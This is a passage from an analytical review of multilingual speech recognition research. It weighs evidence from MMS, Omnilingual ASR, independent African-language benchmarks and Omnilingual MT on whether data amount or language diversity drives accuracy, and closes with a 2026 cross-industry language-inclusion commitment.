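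Amharic, Lao and Malayalam improved, as did Chewa, Fula and Oromo, which XLS-R's pre-training had not covered. English and Spanish became slightly worse. Typological narrowness could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of data, because the new readings added audio in many of these languages. XLS-R was pre-trained on only 38 hours of Malayalam, for example.

Covering more languages also makes a model less accurate if its size stays the same. Pratap and colleagues fine-tuned a billion-parameter model to transcribe 61 languages, then repeated this with up to 1,107. The character error rate on the FLEURS languages rose by 5.1 points, mainly because the model confused languages with one another. When they gave each language about two million parameters of its own, roughly 0.2 per cent of the model's size, the rise shrank to 0.4 points. Most of the rise therefore came from making all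 the languages share every parameter.

The religious readings covered many languages but were weaker training data than recordings of general sentences. For each of 18 languages, Pratap and colleagues fine-tuned one model on ten hours of New Testament readings and another on ten hours of Common Voice, a collection in which many volunteers read general sentences aloud. On FLEURS, the models trained on the readings averaged a CER of 12.2 per cent and the Common Voice models 9.3 per cent. MMS reached a CER of 5 per cent or less in 96 per cent of 1,107 languages, but it was tested on more New Testament readings, often by a speaker it had been trained on.

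### Omnilingual ASR by language group and amount of data

Omnilingual ASR, from November 2025, increased the pre-training audio almost ninefold and enlarged the encoder, which turns sound into representations, to about seven billion parameters. Keren and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on more than 100,000 hours of transcribed speech in 1,690 languages. The most accurate version adds a Transformer decoder of 1.2 billion parameters, which writes the transcript one character at a time.

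That version averaged a CER of 7.1 per cent over 1,570 languages, and 1,237 of them (79 per cent) had a CER of 10 per cent or less. Keren and colleagues sorted the languages into 14 groups, by family where the family was large enough and otherwise by both typology and location. Ten of the groups appear below.

| Group | Languages | Average CER | Share with a CER of 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 83 | 2.0 | 99% |
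| Andes | 67 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Caucasus | 35 | 3.9 | 100% |
| Nilo-Saharan | 56 | 4.4 | 89% |
| Austronesian | 239 | 5.1 | 81% |
| New Guinea | 77 | 5.5 | 82% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 65 | 8.2 | 80% |
| Indo-European | 209 | 9.1 | 74% |
| Atlantic-Congo | 389 | 9.3 | 72% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 92 | 11.8 | 66% |

Indo-European languages dominate the public speech corpora, yet they have the third-highest error rate, while the languages of the Amazon have the lowest. This is weak evidence against an effect of narrowness, because the groups probably differ in their test recordings. For most Amazonian languages the only recordings are likely to be New Testament readings, which are clean and have few speakers. Many Indo-European languages also appear in noisier collections with far more speakers. Keren and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different test sets, so the table shows little about which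 types of language the model handles well.

The results differ much more sharply by amount of data. Among languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, 236 of 249 had a CER below 10 per cent, as did 841 of the 881 with 10 to 50 hours. Only 195 of the 546 languages with less than 10 hours did, and the average CER for this group was 18.0 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the languages with more than 50 hours.

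The type of recording probably explains part of this too. Meta commissioned 3,350 hours of new recordings in 348 languages, an average of under ten hours each, so many of the languages with the least data are probably among them. The speakers answered questions in their own words, often with background noise.

### Balancing the languages in training

Developers can sample a language's recordings more often than its share of the data would suggest. Keren and colleagues used XLS-R's sampling rule, which weights each language by its share of the data raised to a power β. Babu and colleagues list about 69,500 hours of English and 691 of Catalan for XLS-R, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Setting β to 0.5 reduces the ratio of the two languages' weights to about 10 to 1, and 0.25 reduces it to about 3 to 1. The real ratios differ because developers apply the rule within each corpus and then again between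 corpora.

For pre-training, Keren and colleagues set β to 0.5 at both steps and report no tests of other values. For fine-tuning, they tested other values by training seven models of about one billion parameters on the same transcribed recordings, changing only how often each language and corpus was sampled. With no balancing, the average CER over six test collections was 16.63 per cent. With the setting they chose, 0.5 between corpora and 0.25 between languages, it was 14.45 per cent.

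CER fell most for languages with less than ten hours of transcripts, from 26.4 to 23.1 per cent. For languages with more than 50 hours, it fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.5 per cent. Giving every corpus and every language equal weight lowered CER for the languages with least data further, to 21.1 per cent, but raised errors on telephone calls and Common Voice. That setting draws heavily on the New Testament readings, because they cover over a thousand languages, and Keren and colleagues thought it would make the model less robust to other recordings.

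All seven models had the same recordings, so this is good evidence that an unbalanced mix lowers accuracy even when no more data is collected. It does not show whether pre-training is equally sensitive to the mix, or whether the types of language matter regardless of how many hours of each are included.

### Languages left out of fine-tuning

Keren and colleagues also tested 32 languages left out of the transcribed training data, half of them with plenty of recordings elsewhere and half with few. On these languages, a baseline model with a single output layer had an average CER of 26.3 per cent, and a model with the larger decoder had an average of 31.0 per cent.

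They then trained a model to learn from examples. At each training step it received several recordings with their transcripts, all in one language, and had to transcribe another recording in the same language. At test time, a user can give the model a few such examples in a new language without further training. The CER on the 32 languages was 17.6 per cent with five examples and 14.4 per cent with ten. In one comparison with five examples, freezing the encoder during this training raised the CER from 19.3 to 26.5 per cent, which was no better than the baseline.

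These 32 languages were probably in the pre-training audio, although they were absent from fine-tuning. Keren and colleagues do not say that they removed them from that audio or trained a separate encoder without them. German is one of the 32, and the pre-training sources include VoxPopuli and Multilingual LibriSpeech, which both contain German. The pre-training data for XLS-R, which drew on the same two corpora, included over 25,000 hours of German.

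One of their examples fits this reading. For *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"), the baseline wrote *vas comt als nekstes*. That is six errors in 22 characters (27 per cent), but a German speaker could read it aloud and be understood. The model had recognised the sounds and spelled them by the conventions of other languages. With examples, it spelled *was* and *nächstes* correctly. Much of the 26.3 per cent may therefore come from unfamiliar spelling, which a few transcripts can teach. A model might also fail to recognise the sounds of a language absent from both stages, and ten examples might then help much less, so the 14.4 per cent is not a reliable forecast there.

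In a second experiment, with another 32 languages including English and Spanish, Keren and colleagues tested how much the model gains from its examples. Choosing examples close in meaning to the test recording lowered the CER on New Testament readings from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent. When they supplied the test recording itself with its correct transcript, five times over, the CER was still 11.6 per cent, so the model does not reliably copy a transcript it has been given.

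### Breadth and size in pre-training

The most useful comparison for the question of narrowness takes up little space in the paper. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned XLS-R, MMS and their own encoders in the same way on the same transcribed speech. These are the average CERs on five test collections, in per cent:

| Encoder | Pre-training | New Testament readings | Common Voice | FLEURS | Commissioned speech | European audiobooks |
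|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, 1 billion parameters | 128 languages, 436,000 hours | 7.6 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| MMS, 1 billion | 1,406 languages, 491,000 hours | 4.7 | 16.8 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 3.2 |
| Omnilingual, 1 billion | 1,239 identified languages, 4.3 million hours | 4.5 | 16.5 | 8.9 | 24.1 | 3.1 |
| Omnilingual, 7 billion | the same | 3.1 | 15.8 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 2.5 |

XLS-R and MMS have the same size and method and nearly the same hours of pre-training speech, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of more languages. On the New Testament readings, the CER was 2.9 points lower with MMS, but MMS had been pre-trained on recordings from the same source, probably with many of the same voices. On Common Voice it was 2.0 points lower, and MMS had been pre-trained on a later release with 29 more languages. On FLEURS it was unchanged, although MMS had been pre-trained on that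 too. On the commissioned speech, the only collection in the table that covers hundreds of languages and that neither model had been pre-trained on, it was half a point lower.

With an encoder of the same size, pre-training on the much larger Omnilingual corpus lowered the CER on commissioned speech by a further 1.1 points. Enlarging the encoder to seven billion parameters lowered it by 3.3 points. Broader pre-training helped most clearly on recordings similar to those added to the pre-training data, but it helped less than enlarging the model.

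This is evidence against the second half of the argument from narrowness, that expectations learned in pre-training persist after fine-tuning. It is limited because a model pre-trained on 128 languages and then fine-tuned to transcribe 1,690 may learn during fine-tuning much of what its pre-training lacked. A developer with ten minutes of transcripts in one language cannot make up for narrow pre-training this way, unless they start from a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned on many languages.

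Keren and colleagues further trained small models of 300 million parameters on one language at a time, for 11 languages with five to ten hours of transcripts each. Models that started from the version already fine-tuned on all languages did better than those that started from the pre-trained encoder alone, with average character error rates (CER) of 10.3 and 12.6 per cent respectively, calculated from their results. Without any training on a single language, the version fine-tuned on all languages averaged 20.0 per cent. On Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, single-language training lowered the CER from 19.2 to 5.5 per cent.

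The largest Omnilingual model, with over 20 times as many parameters, averaged 11.7 per cent on the 11 languages. A small model can therefore match it after a few hours of specialised training, if the language has several hours of transcripts. At three billion parameters, the ranking of the starting points generally reversed in favour of the pre-trained encoder, though it also had six times as many training steps.

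### New languages and new recordings

These models always did far better on the readings than on the commissioned speech, though the size of the gap depends on the set-up. In languages present in its training, the version that learns from ten examples had a CER of 4.3 per cent on New Testament readings and 23.2 per cent on the commissioned recordings. In another experiment in the same paper, the CER on commissioned speech was about 13 per cent.

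To measure what the newly collected data contributed, Keren and colleagues trained one large model with it and one without. The data consisted of the commissioned recordings and recent additions to Common Voice. In languages that no other transcribed source covered, it lowered the CER from 47.0 to 22.6 per cent. Thirteen languages also appeared in older collections, so the model without the new data had learned to transcribe them. Its CER on the new recordings in those languages was still 39.5 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the full model.

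The new data improved results by 28 points for the 13 familiar languages and by 24 points for the new languages. Thirteen is a small sample, but for these languages the problem was apparently the kind of speech.

A further experiment kept the languages fixed and varied the recordings. A model trained only on New Testament readings, which covered every language in the test, had a CER of 35.7 per cent on FLEURS. Training on all the sources except FLEURS reduced the CER to 20.9 per cent, and including FLEURS reduced it to 12.0 per cent. A corpus with a high language count can therefore still have a narrow range of speakers, subjects and styles.

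### Tests by other researchers

Two independent tests of Omnilingual ASR on African languages suggest very different levels of accuracy. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 39 languages. The largest Omnilingual model had a median CER of 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for MMS and 81 per cent for the largest version of Whisper. The smallest Omnilingual model equalled MMS with a third of the parameters.

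Muchai and colleagues warn that their test data may overlap with some models' training data. The risk is concrete for Omnilingual ASR because the whole benchmark comes from FLEURS, Common Voice, ALFFA, NaijaVoices and the African Next Voices project, all of which Keren and colleagues list among their own sources. NaijaVoices has no standard split between training and test recordings, so Muchai and colleagues drew their own test sample, and Omnilingual ASR may have trained on some of it.

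They also conclude that script and spelling can matter more than the amount of data, since Arabic and Amharic were among the languages with the highest error rates. But those rates are medians over all 52 models, 19 of which were trained only on English. The conclusion held without those 19, but many models transcribe Arabic well, so a median over models built for other languages is a poor guide to how hard Arabic is to transcribe.

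*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested Omnilingual ASR on a corpus published after it, in which speakers of 19 African languages describe pictures in their own words. The largest Omnilingual model had an average word error rate (WER) of 52.3 per cent, from 21.8 in Malagasy to 85.2 in Wolaytta, spoken in Ethiopia. On the 16 languages that MMS also covers, both models averaged 47.8, although Omnilingual is larger and was pre-trained on almost nine times as much audio. Part of the lead that Muchai and colleagues found for Omnilingual may therefore come from familiarity with the test collections, though the two studies also differ in languages and type of speech.

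Training on the language itself made a much larger difference. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Omnilingual with a 300-million-parameter encoder on each language separately, using between 25 and 190 hours of transcripts, and the average WER was 31.5 per cent. One model for all 19 languages, trained for as many steps as each of the separate models, averaged 32.5 per cent. At this scale, sharing a model among languages raised WER by about one point, which agrees with the small loss in accuracy that Pratap and colleagues found once each language had some parameters of its own.

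They also tested whether data from other languages could replace data in the target language. For each of seven languages, they fine-tuned Omnilingual on the other 18 of the 19 languages and tested it on the one left out. Fine-tuning made the model worse every time, by 6 to 47 points, probably because it lost some of what it had learned about the missing language in pre-training. All 19 languages were in Omnilingual's pre-training, so the language left out was missing only from the new round of fine-tuning. With a smaller Whisper model and three languages that Whisper does not support, the WER after training on the other 18 was between 84 and 132 per cent.

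Ten example recordings helped less here than in Meta's own test. The seven-billion-parameter model with examples averaged 50.1 per cent on the seven languages, 19.4 points worse than fine-tuning on the language itself. Olufemi and colleagues compare it with the 300-million-parameter version without examples, which did worse on all seven. But the ordinary seven-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4 per cent without examples on nearly the same recordings, and beat the model with examples on four of the seven languages. For languages that a model has already learned to transcribe, most of the apparent benefit of the examples therefore comes from the model's size. Acholi and Wolaytta were exceptions, with gains of about 14 and 13 points.

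*LoASR-Bench* (2026) covers 25 languages from nine families, including some spoken outside Africa. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts speech, did much better than earlier models and Whisper. The paper credits the model's extensive multilingual pre-training, but the systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. Errors remained higher in languages with non-Latin scripts and much higher in those with less than an hour of data.

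### A text counterpart in 1,600 languages

Meta followed the speech model with a translation system for more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026) describes two versions. One is Llama 3, a general language model, with further pre-training on text in many languages, and it looks up relevant examples as it translates. The other builds on Meta's earlier system for 200 languages. The new models have one to eight billion parameters, and all matched or beat a general model with 70 billion.

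When the researchers translated from English into all 1,600 languages, the general models often failed to write a language with any accuracy, even when they could understand it. The Llama-based version wrote coherently in many more languages, and Costa-jussà considers understanding nearly solved for the languages tested. Brinton and colleagues also found writing harder than reading in translation, and the German spelling errors in speech recognition are a similar case.

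The smaller models were specialised for translation as well as trained on more languages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a broader corpus. Specialisation alone can let a small model outperform a larger general one. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a translation model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text in fewer languages.

### The 2026 joint commitment

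On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations announced a goal in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in current AI models to use AI tools in their own language within five years, by voice as well as in text. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry, and groups that work on African and Indian languages, such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat.

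The full text, in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, lists four areas of work: open language data, benchmarks to track progress, working tools, and safe delivery with protection for privacy, consent and communities' control of their data. It does not commit any signatory to a sum of money, a number of recordings or a list of languages. It also does not define how accurate a tool must be before a speaker counts as served. The signatories agreed to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the following year.

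The commitment is about speakers and amounts of data. It mentions the world's 7,000 languages and their shortage of data, tools and benchmarks, and the press release adds dialect, slang and idiom. Neither document mentions tone, word order, inflection or any other structural feature. The emphasis on open data fits the evidence, since recordings and transcripts in the target language have brought larger gains than any change in the range of other languages.

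However, a target counted in people favours large languages. Adding a click language as small as G|ui would not noticeably change a total of 3.4 billion. Reaching that total would still probably bring in many more types of language than VoxPopuli has, because the under-resourced languages with the most speakers include tonal languages of Africa and verb-final languages of South Asia. The signatories could check this as they design their benchmarks by reporting how many people speak the supported languages and which Grambank or WALS feature values those languages cover.
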